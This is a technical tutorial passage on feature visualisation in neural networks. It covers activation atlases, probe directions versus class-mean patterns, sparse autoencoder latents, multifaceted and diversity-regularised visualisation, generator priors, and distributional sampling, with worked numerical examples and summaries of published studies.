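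The class "fireboat" shows how a cell's top label can mislead. In mixed4d, the cells that support "fireboat" form separate clusters for windows, cranes and water. The windows cluster supports "fireboat" strongly, but it supports "streetcar" even more. The surroundings separate the two classes, with water for the fireboat and buildings for the streetcar. As an invented example, windows might add 2 to the fireboat logit and 3 to the streetcar logit, while water might add 3 to the fireboat logit and nothing to the streetcar logit. Together they favour the fireboat by 5 to 3. Anyone who read only the top label would take the windows cluster for a streetcar detector and miss that it also helps to recognise fireboats.

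A term shared by all logits does not change these labels, but it can change a map of how strongly different cells support one class. Subtracting the attribution for a rival class removes the shared term, as it does in heatmaps.

Reasonable evidence supports the linear estimate. In *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024) calculated the total attribution of a layer for 20 random logits on all the ImageNet validation photographs. In several networks, this total correlated almost perfectly with the logits for most layers, but much less for very early layers and for pixels. This tests only the total, which can be right even if the shares of individual cells are wrong. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* also warns that many attribution methods seem unreliable, but considers them well founded between adjacent layers.

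Carter and colleagues checked this more directly by comparing "grey whale" with "great white shark". On the shark side of the atlas, one image resembled the red stitching on a baseball. When they pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, the network's top class changed to great white shark. They tested ten such patches, for several pairs of classes, each on 1,000 training photographs. About two in five photographs changed to the intended class, or about half when the patch was the best size and in the best corner. The atlas evidently showed something that the network uses, although the researchers picked the patches by hand and tested only one network.

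The same approach works for a single hidden neuron. Hamblin and colleagues replaced the logit with the neuron's activation and kept each earlier neuron's contribution separate. They then arranged photographs on a map by these contributions, so that nearby photographs excite or inhibit the neuron for similar reasons. In deep layers, however, many neurons had large contributions from the same photographs. Superposition could cause this, in which case some of the contributions would be interference unrelated to the neuron's feature.

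### Averages, distances and missing inputs

Averaging activation vectors can give a vector that no image produces. For example, if a cell contains (10, 0) and (0, 10), its average is (5, 5), but for neurons like the two grating detectors, there may be no image that makes both activations positive. Maximisation produces a picture even then, so we can check for this problem by measuring the angle between the average and the finished image's activation vector, or by inverting the average and measuring how far the resulting image's activation vector is from it. The label may also not match the picture, because the attribution comes from the individual vectors and the picture from their average.

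Clustering the vectors directly should give averages closer to real activations. Carter and colleagues tried several clustering methods, including k-means, but judged the resulting images worse and harder to interpret.

The flat map necessarily distorts distances. In 512 dimensions, 513 points can all be equally far from one another, but on a plane only three can. Neighbouring cells may therefore be far apart in activation space, and similar vectors may end up in different regions. Carter and colleagues traced paths across the atlas along which the number of fruits or people seemed to grow, but they did not know how these paths run in the original space. The UMAP or t-SNE settings and the grid size also affect the result. Regions can change position between atlases, which makes it hard to compare layers or networks.

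An atlas can only contain what was in the sample. People in the InceptionV1 atlas had rather uniform skin colour, which Carter and colleagues suspect reflects the training photographs. Rare combinations can disappear even if they are in the data. If one photograph in 100,000 produces a combination, a million photographs yield at most ten examples, and Lucid's code leaves out cells with ten vectors or fewer. An atlas also doesn't show what would happen if two distant regions were active together. To see that, we have to construct the combined direction ourselves.

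## Choosing a direction worth visualising

Activation maximisation produces an image for any direction in activation space. If we fill v with 512 random numbers, the program will find an image with a high h·v, which may well contain something like fur or an eye. So the image alone is not evidence that the network uses the direction, and we need another reason to choose it.

### Neurons and random directions

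Early evidence suggested that single neurons, the obvious candidates, are no easier to interpret than random directions in activation space. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) ranked held-out images by the activation of one unit, then by the dot product of the layer's activations with a random direction. On a network for handwritten digits, the top images for one unit shared a round stroke at the bottom, and those for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. Results for AlexNet on photographs looked similar. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the activation space as a whole, rather than individual units, contains the meaning.

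They judged the images by eye and looked only at the top few. This is a weak test. Similar images tend to have similar activation vectors, so the images furthest along almost any direction will probably have something in common.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the viewer with a score. They used a collection of images with labels for 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes, most of them marked pixel by pixel. For each channel, they highlighted the positions with the highest 0.5% of activations and compared the highlighted area with the labelled area for each concept:

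IoU = area in both / area in either

The areas are totals over the dataset. A channel counts as a detector if its best IoU is above 0.04, which is a low threshold. If a channel highlights 1,000 pixels, a concept covers 1,500 and they share 100, the IoU is 100/2,400 ≈ 0.042, which is just enough. A layer's score is the number of different concepts its channels detect.

Bau and colleagues applied this to the 256 channels of conv5, the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet that classifies scenes. When they rotated the activation space at random, replacing the channels with 256 random perpendicular directions, they found 80% fewer unique detectors. Smaller rotations caused smaller drops. A rotation Q loses no information, since the next layer can reverse it to recover h = QᵀQh.

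In a longer study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one for scenes and one for ImageNet. The number of interpretable units fell in both. When they retrained the later layers of the scene network, accuracy reached 51.7% with the rotated activations and 51.9% with the original ones, so a layer can be about as useful to the network with far fewer interpretable units.

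One of their examples helps to explain the disagreement with Szegedy and colleagues. The best random direction for heads had very consistent top images, but over the whole dataset it matched heads less well than the best single channel did. Someone who looked only at the top images would have missed the difference.

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert concluded in *Feature Visualization* that random directions can be interpretable, but less often than neurons. This intermediate position is compatible with both earlier results. It also suggests optimising a few random directions with the same settings, as a control, to see how meaningful those images look.

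The 80% drop comes from comparing single neurons only with random directions, and only on concepts labelled in the dataset, so it does not show that single neurons are the best directions available.

### The role of the activation function

The advantage of neurons seems to depend on the activation function that follows them. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, repeated the rotation test on three ImageNet classifiers. In an ordinary ResNet-50, which applies a ReLU to the output of each block, rotation again reduced the number of interpretable units. When they trained a ResNet-50 without that ReLU, rotation made no difference. In a ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design that also has no activation function at that point, rotation increased the number.

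A ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which makes the axes different from other directions. For example, it turns both (1, −1) and (1, −3) into (1, 0), so later layers cannot distinguish them. If we first rotate the space by 45°, the vectors become (1.41, 0) and (2.83, −1.41), and the ReLU gives (1.41, 0) and (2.83, 0). A weighted sum of these outputs is the same for both vectors only if the first neuron's weight is zero, so the next layer cannot undo the rotation.

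Godfrey and colleagues proved that the next layer's weights can undo an invertible linear change made before a ReLU only if the change reorders the neurons, multiplies each by a positive number, or both. None of these changes the set of axes. Without an activation function, the next layer can undo any rotation, so nothing in the architecture encourages features to line up with neurons during training.

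This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The two networks without the ReLU had far fewer units that matched a concept to begin with, so fewer matches could be lost. The proof also leaves out other influences on training, such as weight decay.

In *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) rotated a layer of a small classifier before its activation function, froze it and retrained the later layers. Accuracy fell substantially and did not recover. This does not conflict with the result of Zhou and colleagues' retraining experiment, which applied the rotation after the activation function, where the next layer can reverse it.

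Brown and colleagues also compared networks trained from different random starts. Even after they paired the most similar neurons, the correlation between the networks hardly increased as the layers became up to 32 times wider. So neurons matter within a network, but another network trained on the same task may not have the same ones.

Single neurons are a sensible first choice after a ReLU. The case for starting with them is weaker where no activation function follows, as in the running sum between the blocks of a transformer. In either case, if a layer stores features in superposition, many useful directions will lie between the neuron axes.

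### Where other directions come from

A class's output weights and recorded activation vectors are two ready-made sources of directions. Several other methods derive directions from many recorded vectors at once:

| Source | How to compute the direction | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe or concept activation vector | Train a linear classifier to separate examples with and without a concept, and take its weights | A flat boundary separates the two groups |
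| Class-mean difference | Subtract the average vector without the concept from the average vector with it | The groups differ only in the concept, on average |
| Matrix factorisation | Approximate all recorded vectors as mixtures of a few shared directions | The layer combines a small number of parts |
| Sparse autoencoder | Learn many directions, only a few of which contribute to each vector | Each input contains few of the possible features |

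The probe and the class-mean difference need labelled examples, so they can only find concepts someone has already thought of. The other two need no labels, but someone then has to work out what each direction means.

### Probes and concept activation vectors

A linear probe is a linear classifier that takes a layer's activations as input. To get a direction for "striped", we record activation vectors for striped images and other images, then train the probe to tell them apart. The probe's weight vector, called a concept activation vector (CAV), is perpendicular to the boundary between the two groups and by convention points to the striped side.

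High probe accuracy suggests that the layer contains information about stripes, but not that later layers use it. The probe's weight vector also depends on the training examples, and *Concept activation vectors* (2025) treats it as a random quantity with a mean and a covariance. Before interpreting a picture made from one weight vector, it is worth training the probe several times with different non-striped images and checking that the weight vectors agree.

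A probe's weights can also differ from the direction in which the activations move when the concept appears. Suppose neuron 1 responds to stripes and to brightness, while neuron 2 responds only to brightness. Let s be 1 for a striped image and 0 otherwise, and let n be the brightness:

a₁ = s + n

a₂ = n

If both groups of images are equally bright on average, the class-mean difference is (1, 0). Adding stripes moves the activation vector in this direction. But the best classifier has the weights (1, −1), because a₁ − a₂ = s whatever the brightness. Neuron 2 does not respond to stripes and gets a negative weight only to cancel out the brightness in neuron 1.

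Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, call the weight vector a filter and the class-mean difference a pattern. The general formula for the pattern, which *From Hope to Safety* (2023) also uses, is

v = Σ (a − ā)(t − t̄)

where a is the activation vector of an example, t is its label, the bars mark averages, and the sum runs over all examples. With only two label values, v points along the class-mean difference.

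To test which direction is more accurate, Pahde and colleagues made pairs of images with and without a concept by adding timestamps to pictures of skin lesions, brightening X-rays of hands, and changing parts of synthetic birds. The change in activations within each pair gave the true direction. The pattern was closer than the filter to the true direction for all three concepts and in all 13 convolutional layers of a VGG16. The filter was better at separating the examples, which is what its training optimises.

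### Which of the two should we maximise?

It may seem to follow that the pattern is the better target for an image, but this depends on the objective. In the two-neuron example, compare an image that has stripes with images that are only bright:

| Image | Activations | Dot product with (1, 0) | Dot product with (1, −1) | Cosine with (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes, brightness 0 | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
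| No stripes, brightness 1 | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0.71 |
| No stripes, brightness 3 | (3, 3) | 3 | 0 | 0.71 |

Maximising the dot product with the pattern could simply produce a bright image, whereas the dot product with the probe's weights increases only with stripes. The probe is the better choice here for a plain dot product because it takes neuron 2 into account.

The pattern suits objectives that compare the whole activation vector with a target. Feature inversion does this, and the cosine weighting from activation atlases does it partly. With the cosine raised to the fourth power, an image with only brightness would need a brightness above 4 to outscore the striped image.

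Whitening the difference between two class means gives a direction close to that of a probe. Linear discriminant analysis, a standard kind of linear classifier, uses the weights Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), where μ₁ and μ₀ are the class means and Σ is the covariance within the classes. Lucid's code applies much the same correction when it replaces v with M⁻¹v.

Probe weights are sensitive to the random seed and the strength of regularisation when there are few examples. They also depend on the scale of each neuron. In a toy experiment, Pahde and colleagues multiplied the axis that carried the concept by 1,000, and the classifier's weight on it shrank in proportion. They also found that, for the timestamp concept, the pattern's largest weights were on neurons that respond to timestamps, while the filter's largest weights included unrelated neurons.

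### Does the network use the direction?

CAVs were introduced for a test called TCAV, which asks whether a concept affects a class. It measures how the class logit z_c changes when the activation vector h moves a little along v:

sensitivity = v·∇_h z_c

The TCAV score is the share of images containing the concept for which this number is positive. A score near 0.5 suggests little influence.

The pattern is the right direction here, because we want to know what happens when the concept increases. In the two-neuron example, suppose a class logit equals a₂, so it depends only on brightness. The sensitivity along the pattern, (1, 0), is 0, which is correct. Along the probe's weights it is −1, which wrongly implies that adding stripes lowers the logit.

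Pahde and colleagues checked this on the synthetic birds, where a single part, such as the wings or the beak, defines each class, so a good classifier has to use that part. The TCAV scores showed the strongest possible influence for all three networks (ResNet18, VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0) with patterns, but only for ResNet18 with filters.

In another experiment, they retrained networks with a penalty on sensitivity to the timestamp direction. In VGG16, the share of the evidence that a heatmap method assigned to the timestamp fell from 62% to 26% with the pattern, but only to 54% with the best of four filters. The choice between pattern and filter hardly mattered for the other two networks. With the pattern, the share fell from 30% to 28% in ResNet18 and from 55% to 52% in EfficientNet-B0.

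### Matrix factorisation

Factorisation looks for directions that many activation vectors share. Put the recorded vectors in the rows of a matrix A and approximate it as

A ≈ UV

Each row of V is a direction, and each row of U contains the amounts of these directions in one recorded vector. Non-negative matrix factorisation requires every number in U and V to be zero or above, which suits activations after a ReLU. For example, the vectors (4, 0, 2), (2, 0, 1) and (0, 3, 0) are mixtures of two directions, (2, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0). The amounts are 2 and 0 for the first vector, 1 and 0 for the second, and 0 and 3 for the third.

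Factorising activations is a good way to summarise a photograph or a class with a handful of images. But the user has to choose the number of directions, and the answer may not be unique. For example, the vectors (2, 1) and (1, 2) can be described exactly as mixtures of the axes (1, 0) and (0, 1), or by using (2, 1) and (1, 2) themselves as the directions. These two factorisations give different targets and probably different images. Choosing between them is only possible with more data or an extra requirement such as sparsity.

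### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) adds this requirement and usually learns more directions than the layer has neurons. It approximates each activation vector h as

h ≈ b + Σ_i f_i(h)·d_i

where b is a constant vector, d_i is the decoder direction of latent i, and f_i(h) is how strongly the latent is active. In the common ReLU version, the encoder computes

f_i(h) = ReLU(w_i·h + c_i)

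with its own weights w_i and bias c_i. Training minimises the squared error of the approximation plus a penalty on the sum of the f_i, which keeps most latents at zero for any one input.

Each latent therefore has two directions. The encoder weights w_i determine what activates the latent, and the decoder direction d_i is what the latent contributes to the reconstruction. They correspond roughly to the filter and the pattern. Suppose two latents in a layer with two neurons have the decoder directions d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.6, 0.8). If only the second feature is present, with strength 5, then h = (3, 4). The dot product of h with d₁ is 3, although the first feature is absent. With encoder weights w₁ = (1, −0.75), the dot product is instead 3 − 3 = 0.

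To find out what activates a latent, we should maximise the encoder's output, because following the decoder direction can produce an image of a related feature instead. The decoder direction is the right choice for steering, where we add the latent to the network's activations and observe the effect. In *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) use both the encoder and the decoder. They infer a latent's possible meaning from real images that activate it, and test its influence by changing the activations along the decoder direction.

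If the latent is inactive on the starting noise, the ReLU blocks the gradient. We can then maximise the value before the ReLU, w_i·h + c_i, which is the usual objective for a direction with v = w_i.

### Results on image classifiers

In an early application of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to vision, *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained SAEs on five early layers of InceptionV1, the network in which Olah and colleagues had found many polysemantic neurons. The SAEs had two to eight times as many latents as the layers had neurons, and Gorton studied the latents using optimised images and photographs.

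One neuron that earlier researchers could not categorise contributed to several latents for brightness gradients at various angles, colour contrast and more complex textures. Another neuron, which responded to boundaries with fur on one side, split into a latent for boundaries in general and one for fur boundaries. Drawings of curves at many angles revealed latents for orientations that no single neuron covered.

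One of the SAE's latents was probably a mistake. The SAE split a "double curve" neuron, which responds to curves in two very different orientations, mainly into three latents. Two of them each responded to one of the curves, but the third responded to both, like the original neuron. When Gorton strengthened the sparsity penalty, the maximum activation of this third latent fell, while the maximum activations of the other two rose. The third latent may therefore have been a product of the SAE's settings rather than a real feature of the network, which an optimised image of it would not have shown. Gorton presented all these cases as examples, not as a systematic survey.

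In *SALVE*, Flovik (2025) visualised SAE latents and then modified the network, a ResNet-18 that sorts photographs into ten classes. The SAE decomposed the 512 activations that feed directly into the network's logits. Starting from noise, Flovik optimised an image to maximise the encoder's output for one latent, using random transformations and penalties on contrast and total variation. Circular shapes emerged and then took on the texture of golf balls.

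The decoder then guided a permanent edit of the output weights. To suppress a latent, Flovik replaced the weight w_cj from neuron j to class c by

w_cj · max(0, 1 − α|d_j|)

where d_j is neuron j's entry in the latent's decoder direction and α sets the strength. With α = 1, a weight of 2 becomes 1 if d_j is 0.5 and stays at 2 if d_j is 0. Suppressing the "church" latent reduced the accuracy for churches to almost zero and left the other classes largely unaffected.

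This is much better evidence that the network depends on the neurons in the combination than a recognisable image would be. However, most classes in this layer had their own dominant latent, and an image for such a latent may not add much to an image for the class logit.

A latent for towers was more informative, because it was active for both churches and petrol pumps. Suppressing it lowered the accuracy for petrol pumps but hardly changed it for churches. Flovik suggests that the network recognises churches by several other features, such as stained glass, but relies on the tower feature to recognise some old, column-shaped pumps.

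In tests by Yamauchi and colleagues, SAE latents worked better than neurons in vision transformers but not in convolutional networks.

### Results on a diffusion model

Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, extended the approach to Stable Diffusion 1.5, a diffusion model with up to 1,000 steps. They compared single channels of one layer with latents of an SAE trained on the same layer. A latent can be active at different stages for different reasons, so they made separate images for up to three stages at which it was often active.

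The program directly adjusted the compressed version of the picture that the model works on, with the encoder's output as the objective. Szokalski and Modrzejewski made a starting image by generating a picture while adding a multiple of the latent's decoder direction to the layer. Without such a starting image, every channel and latent they tested in this comparison produced noise.

The images for single channels were mostly hard to interpret. One mixed eyes, noses, paws and feathers. Another showed butterfly shapes at one stage and noise at two others. Many SAE latents gave clearer results:

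- **Diagonal composition.** One latent produced strokes from the top left to the bottom right at every stage. The photographs and paintings that activated it had no object in common, so the shared diagonal was hard to spot without the optimised image.
- **Human figure.** Another latent produced a figure at two of its three stages. At the third, the images stayed plain and resembled the starting image.
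- **Cables.** A third latent at first gave a muddy texture. With stronger random transformations, it gave cable-like shapes, which also appeared in the dataset examples.

The decoder direction has already influenced the starting image, which is a possible weakness. That influence is unlikely to explain the result for the diagonal latent, because steering alone did not produce consistent diagonals. It is harder to rule out for a latent whose optimised image contained faded flowers, because strong steering had already produced clear flowers.

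The comparison with single channels also has limits. Channels and latents needed different regularisers and starting strengths, so the SAE was not the only difference. Szokalski and Modrzejewski judged the images by eye, for one layer of one model, and reported "many" clear latents without giving a proportion.

### Are SAE latents the right units?

SAE training rewards accurate and sparse reconstruction, so it may not find the features the network uses. Suppose two features always occur together with strength 1, along perpendicular directions. Two separate latents with unit-length decoder directions would each have an activation of 1, for a total of 2. A single latent along the diagonal reconstructs the same vector with an activation of 1.41, so merging the features lowers the sparsity penalty, even if later layers use them separately.

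Flovik trained the SAE ten times and found that the learned directions could differ between runs, although suppressing the dominant latent for a class had a consistent effect. A latent's influence on the class may therefore be more reliable than the exact direction we visualise. A reasonable precaution is to train a second SAE and check whether a similar latent appears.

A deeper objection is that a direction doesn't fully specify a latent. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out that people interpret a latent through the inputs that activate it, which depend on its bias as well as its direction. They therefore treat both concepts and latents as sets of inputs, and ask when the sets can match. A latent's set may not correspond to any concept that people have a word for.

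They also proved that some concepts are out of reach for a single latent, or even for a group of latents that must all be active. A simple case needs only one neuron, before any ReLU, with activations of −1, 0 and 1:

- If the concept is present only at 0, no single ReLU latent can pick it out, because a latent is active on everything to one side of a threshold. Two latents can do it together, one active above −0.5 and the other below 0.5.
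- If the concept is present at −1 and 1 but not at 0, no group can pick it out. Any latent that is active at both ends is also active in the middle.

This matters for optimised images because, when the concept is at 0, maximising the latent that is active above −0.5 pushes the neuron's value towards 1 and beyond, away from the concept. An image that makes both latents moderately active would illustrate the concept better.

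High activations can mislead in other cases too. The diagonal latent in Stable Diffusion reached 10.6 in an optimised image, but its maximum in normal operation is 3 to 4. Gorton looked at photographs from ten equal ranges of activation between zero and the maximum, which gives a better idea of what a latent responds to at ordinary levels.

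## Getting several plausible images instead of one extreme one

Even for a well-chosen direction, activation maximisation normally produces a single image, the best the optimiser can find. That image may show only one facet of what a unit detects, or combine several into something that doesn't exist. It can also be far more extreme than any natural input, as the image for the diagonal latent was.

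### Why facets get fused

Maximising a class logit favours images that fuse several forms of the class, because the logit is a weighted sum of activations. Suppose the logit for "orange" depends on two neurons in the last hidden layer, one for whole fruit and one for slices, each with an output weight of 1. A photograph of a whole orange gives activations of (10, 0) and a photograph of slices gives (0, 10), so both have a logit of 10. An image filled with patches of both might reach (8, 8), for a logit of 16, even if the patches don't form a sensible scene.

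Wei, Zhou and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Intra-Class Knowledge Inside CNN*, tried to separate the facets by changing which neurons count. They recorded the last hidden layer's activation vectors for photographs of one class and clustered them. The clusters differed in the scale, angle, colour, state or content of the object. For each cluster they then raised the class score with a mask on the layer, so that the objective was in effect

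z_c = Σ_j m_j·w_cj·h_j

where m_j is 1 if neuron j is on for the cluster and 0 if it is off. In the orange example, the mask for slices removes the whole-fruit neuron. The fused image then scores 8 and the image of slices scores 10. (*Feature Visualization* describes this method as optimising for the cluster centres, but the cluster only determines which neurons count. The image need not reproduce the centre's activation vector.)

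Masking positions instead of neurons showed which features the network associates with each part of the image. For "terrier", every region produced dog heads. For "monastery", the top produced domes, the middle produced windows, and the bottom produced doors.

Masking alters the network that classifies photographs, so these images are harder to interpret. Wei and colleagues also switched off a random half of the neurons in two hidden layers, and different random masks again produced different styles of object. The mask affected the style more than the starting noise did. A distinct style is therefore not by itself evidence that the network treats a cluster as a separate kind of thing.

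### Starting from different photographs

Erhan and colleagues had usually got the same final image from different random starts. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, therefore chose the starts deliberately and left the objective alone:

1. Record the 4,096 activations of CaffeNet's last hidden layer for each of the roughly 1,300 training photographs of a class.
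2. Compress each vector to 50 numbers with principal component analysis, then to two with t-SNE.
3. Divide the resulting points into ten clusters.
4. Average the 15 photographs nearest to each cluster's centre, pixel by pixel.
5. Start activation maximisation from this blurry average.

For "grocery store", the method generated images of rows of produce, a scene with a cashier and a shopfront seen from the car park. For "bow tie", it generated images of a tie on a white background, people wearing ties and cats wearing ties. The network's top class for some of the grocery images was "custard apple" or "fig", with "grocery store" second. Hidden neurons in the first two layers had no noticeable facets. From the third layer on, the differences between facets grew from small changes in pose and colour to different objects.

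The starting image also affects the result, though. The average image for "milk can" contained a blurry brown surface, which the optimisation turned into a table. The table is therefore weak evidence that the network responds to tables.

The cases where the optimisation moved away from its starting image are more informative. It turned photographs of stuffed or cut-open peppers into whole peppers. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the network may never have learned to associate stuffing with peppers, or that whole peppers are so common that the optimisation drifts towards them from many starting points. When they started from a photograph of a fish and maximised "fishing reel", the optimisation added more fish instead of reels, which suggests that fish raise the "fishing reel" logit.

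The method worked least well on some hidden neurons in the fully connected layers, where it would have been most useful. These neurons responded to very different photographs, but the method gave the same image from every start. For one neuron, it produced a yellow dog whether the starting image came from photographs of photocopiers or trucks. The user also has to choose the number of clusters, and choosing ten produces ten images whether or not the unit has ten facets.

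### Rewarding images for being different

*Feature Visualization* describes a method that needs no photographs. The program optimises several images at once and rewards them for differing. For each image it computes a Gram matrix, which it borrows from artistic style transfer:

G_ij = Σ_{x,y} A_i(x, y)·A_j(x, y)

Here A_i(x, y) is the activation of channel i at position (x, y), so G_ij is large when channels i and j are strongly active in the same places. The diversity term compares the matrices of every pair of images a and b:

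D = −Σ_a Σ_{b≠a} vec(G_a)·vec(G_b) / (‖vec(G_a)‖ ‖vec(G_b)‖)

Here vec flattens a matrix into a vector, so each fraction is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The program maximises D together with the activations.

Suppose a layer has one channel for fur and one for feathers. The Gram matrix, written as a list, is (n, 0, 0, 0) for an image of only fur and (0, 0, 0, n) for an image of only feathers. The cosine between these lists is 0, the best possible value for activations after a ReLU. Shifting the fur sideways doesn't change its Gram matrix, so two shifted copies have a cosine of 1. The term therefore rewards differences in textures and combinations of features, but not in their positions.

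Without the diversity term, the image for one neuron in InceptionV1's layer mixed4a resembled the top of a dog's head, with two eyes and downward curves. With it, some of the images had no eyes and one had upward curves, which suggested that the neuron mostly detects fur. Photographs supported this, including one of a spoon with a colour and texture like dog fur. A neuron in mixed5a responded to several kinds of ball. For the polysemantic unit 55 in mixed4e, the term produced images of cats, foxes and cars.

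*Feature Visualization* also reports artefacts. The pressure to differ can introduce unrelated details such as eyes, and it may not divide a feature where a person would, for example into footballs, golf balls and tennis balls. Clusters of photographs give more natural divisions, but they may be less helpful for predicting how the network behaves on other data. With a large enough weight, the diversity term could make almost any neuron look multifaceted, so it is sensible to record the activation for each image and discard those where it is low. (Adding a second neuron to the objective can also bring out an unusual facet, as with the lobster and the candle.)

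### Generator networks and a check on what they add

None of these methods guarantees a plausible image. The optimisation needs an image prior for that. The strongest possible prior would restrict the optimisation to existing photographs, which are realistic but contain many things the unit does not respond to. More generally, a stronger prior gives clearer images but makes it harder to tell what came from the network.

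Wei and colleagues made six versions of one picture in very different colours, and the activations of the last convolutional layer differed by less than 1% between them. To get natural colours, they penalised the distance between patches of the image and similar patches from real photographs. Because the activations constrain colour so weakly, the colours in their images come largely from the photographs.

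A generator network is a much stronger prior, because the program adjusts only the numbers in the generator's input code and can reach only images the generator can produce. For their elephant images, Nguyen and colleagues used a generator trained to reconstruct photographs from the activations of a fully connected layer in CaffeNet. They also kept each number in the code between zero and an upper limit derived from real photographs, which improved the images substantially. They chose the other settings by picking the best-looking results, and found no correlation between a neuron's activation and how recognisable its image was.

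To find out how much the generator contributed, they kept it the same and trained three new classifiers, each on 1,000 ordinary classes and 1,000 altered ones. For the altered classes, they shuffled the quarters of each photograph for the first network, swapped the colour channels for the second and blurred the photographs for the third. The generated images for altered classes showed cut-up objects, swapped colours and washed-out details respectively, while those for ordinary classes often looked normal. So the generator did not simply impose its own layout, colours and sharpness.

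A second experiment tested whether the images follow the facets that a unit has learned. The images for some classes never showed a whole, typical object. The "school bus" image had a bus off to one side, and images for dog classes often showed patches of fur. Nguyen and colleagues took five such classes (school bus, cup, Irish terrier, tabby cat and hartebeest), moved all the typical photographs of each into a separate new class, and trained a network on the resulting 1,005 classes. The new classes gave typical images, such as an entire bus with wheels and windows or a terrier standing on its feet. The original classes, left with the other photographs, still gave the same kind of untypical image.

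Typical photographs made up only 2% of the original school bus class and 3% of the tabby class, compared with 31% for "table lamp" and 49% for "brambling", which both gave typical images. The percentage doesn't explain everything, because "joystick", which often gave typical images, had 19%, about the same as "cup" at 18%. Still, the experiment is good evidence that an odd image can reflect what the unit learned rather than a failure of the method.

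Both checks used networks with the same design as the one the generator was trained to invert. Images were worse for GoogLeNet and worse still for a 50-layer ResNet. The generator also drew faces badly, so it may be the reason a face is missing from an image.

### Matching the statistics of photographs

A weaker prior can use a few statistics of photographs instead of a complete model of them. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) introduced MACO, which fixes the strength of each Fourier wave at its value in a typical image and lets only the phases change. This prevents fine ripples from growing stronger than they are in photographs, but the program can still fill the image with copies of one fragment.

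*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts a new image until the activations in each channel have the same distribution as in 50 reference images, instead of maximising the activation. The reference images are random training photographs of the class when visualising a class, and the most strongly activating patches when visualising a hidden neuron.

*VITAL* compares two distributions by sorting their values. Suppose a channel has activations of 9, 1, 8 and 7 at four positions of the new image, and 0, 5, 1 and 0 in a reference photograph. Each value in the new image gets the reference value of the same rank as its target, so the targets are 5, 0, 1 and 0. The loss is the mean squared difference, (16 + 1 + 49 + 49)/4 = 28.75. The photograph contains the feature in one place, and the loss pushes the new image to show it once too, rather than repeat it. With several reference images,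 the program averages their sorted values first.

The table gives the share of class images that the visualised network assigned to the intended class. It also gives the share recognised by CLIP, which was not used to make the images.

| Images | ResNet50 itself | CLIP, for ResNet50 | Vision transformer itself | CLIP, for the transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% | 24.9% | 17.5% |
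| *VITAL* | 99.9% | 66.6% | 89.6% | 56.0% |
| Photographs | – | 69.1% | – | 65.8% |

These are large improvements in clarity. But to visualise a class, *VITAL* fits the image to photographs of that class, and its objective does not include the logit. A feature common in the photographs can therefore appear in the image even if the network does not use it for classification.

For hidden neurons, Görgün and colleagues reduce this problem by multiplying each activation by a relevance score, which estimates how much that activation contributes to the target neuron. The same approach works for a direction if the relevance calculation starts from the direction's weights. When they tried relevance scores on the class "agaric", the image changed from a whole mushroom to little more than the cap and its spore colour. They describe the choice as a trade-off between how easily people understand the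 image and how faithful it is to the network's reasoning.

In a study with 58 participants, people gave *VITAL* images higher ratings than the alternatives for how well they matched a class name or a set of reference photographs. When they had to describe an image in their own words, their descriptions were also closer to the correct class name. The comparison with reference photographs favours *VITAL*, because the program had fitted its images to photographs of just that kind. (Whether an image helps people predict a neuron's responses is a separate test.)

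Across 90 hidden neurons in ResNet50, MACO's images activated the neurons less than the 50 most activating photographs did on average, while *VITAL*'s images activated them slightly more. So activation maximisation does not always produce extreme images, at least when the constraints are tight. *VITAL*'s sorting discards the positions of the activations, and some of its images, including one of a Persian cat, had an unrealistic structure.

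### Sampling instead of maximising

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose replacing the single best image with a whole distribution of images. Let p(x) be the distribution of natural images and s(x) the activation we want to understand. They look for a new distribution q in which the average activation is at least some level m, and which otherwise differs from p as little as possible. The measure of difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

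KL(q‖p) = Σ_x q(x)·log(q(x)/p(x))

It is zero when q and p are the same. To minimise it under the constraint, we add a multiplier β for the average activation and a constant to make the probabilities sum to one. Setting the derivative for each image to zero gives

log(q(x)/p(x)) = βs(x) + constant

and therefore

q(x) = p(x)·exp(βs(x)) / Z

where Z makes the total probability one. With β = 0, q consists of ordinary photographs. Raising β makes strongly activating images more common without excluding the others. Zhou and colleagues call this the KL-minimal soft-constraint principle.

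Suppose, for example, that a latent has an activation of 4 for tennis balls, 2 for tennis courts without a visible ball and 0 for everything else.

| Distribution | Other images | Courts | Balls | Average activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural images | 90% | 9% | 1% | 0.22 |
| Reweighted, β = 1.2 | 29% | 32% | 39% | 2.2 |
| Only activations above 1 | 0% | 90% | 10% | 2.2 |
| Single maximum | 0% | 0% | 100% | 4 |

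The single maximum does not show the courts. Thresholding gives the same average activation as reweighting, but most of its images only just pass the threshold, and its distribution diverges more from the distribution of natural images, p (2.3 against 1.5). The reweighted distribution is always at least as close to p as a thresholded one with the same average activation. However, 29% of the images from the reweighted distribution do not activate the latent at all, so we still have to check the activation of every sample.

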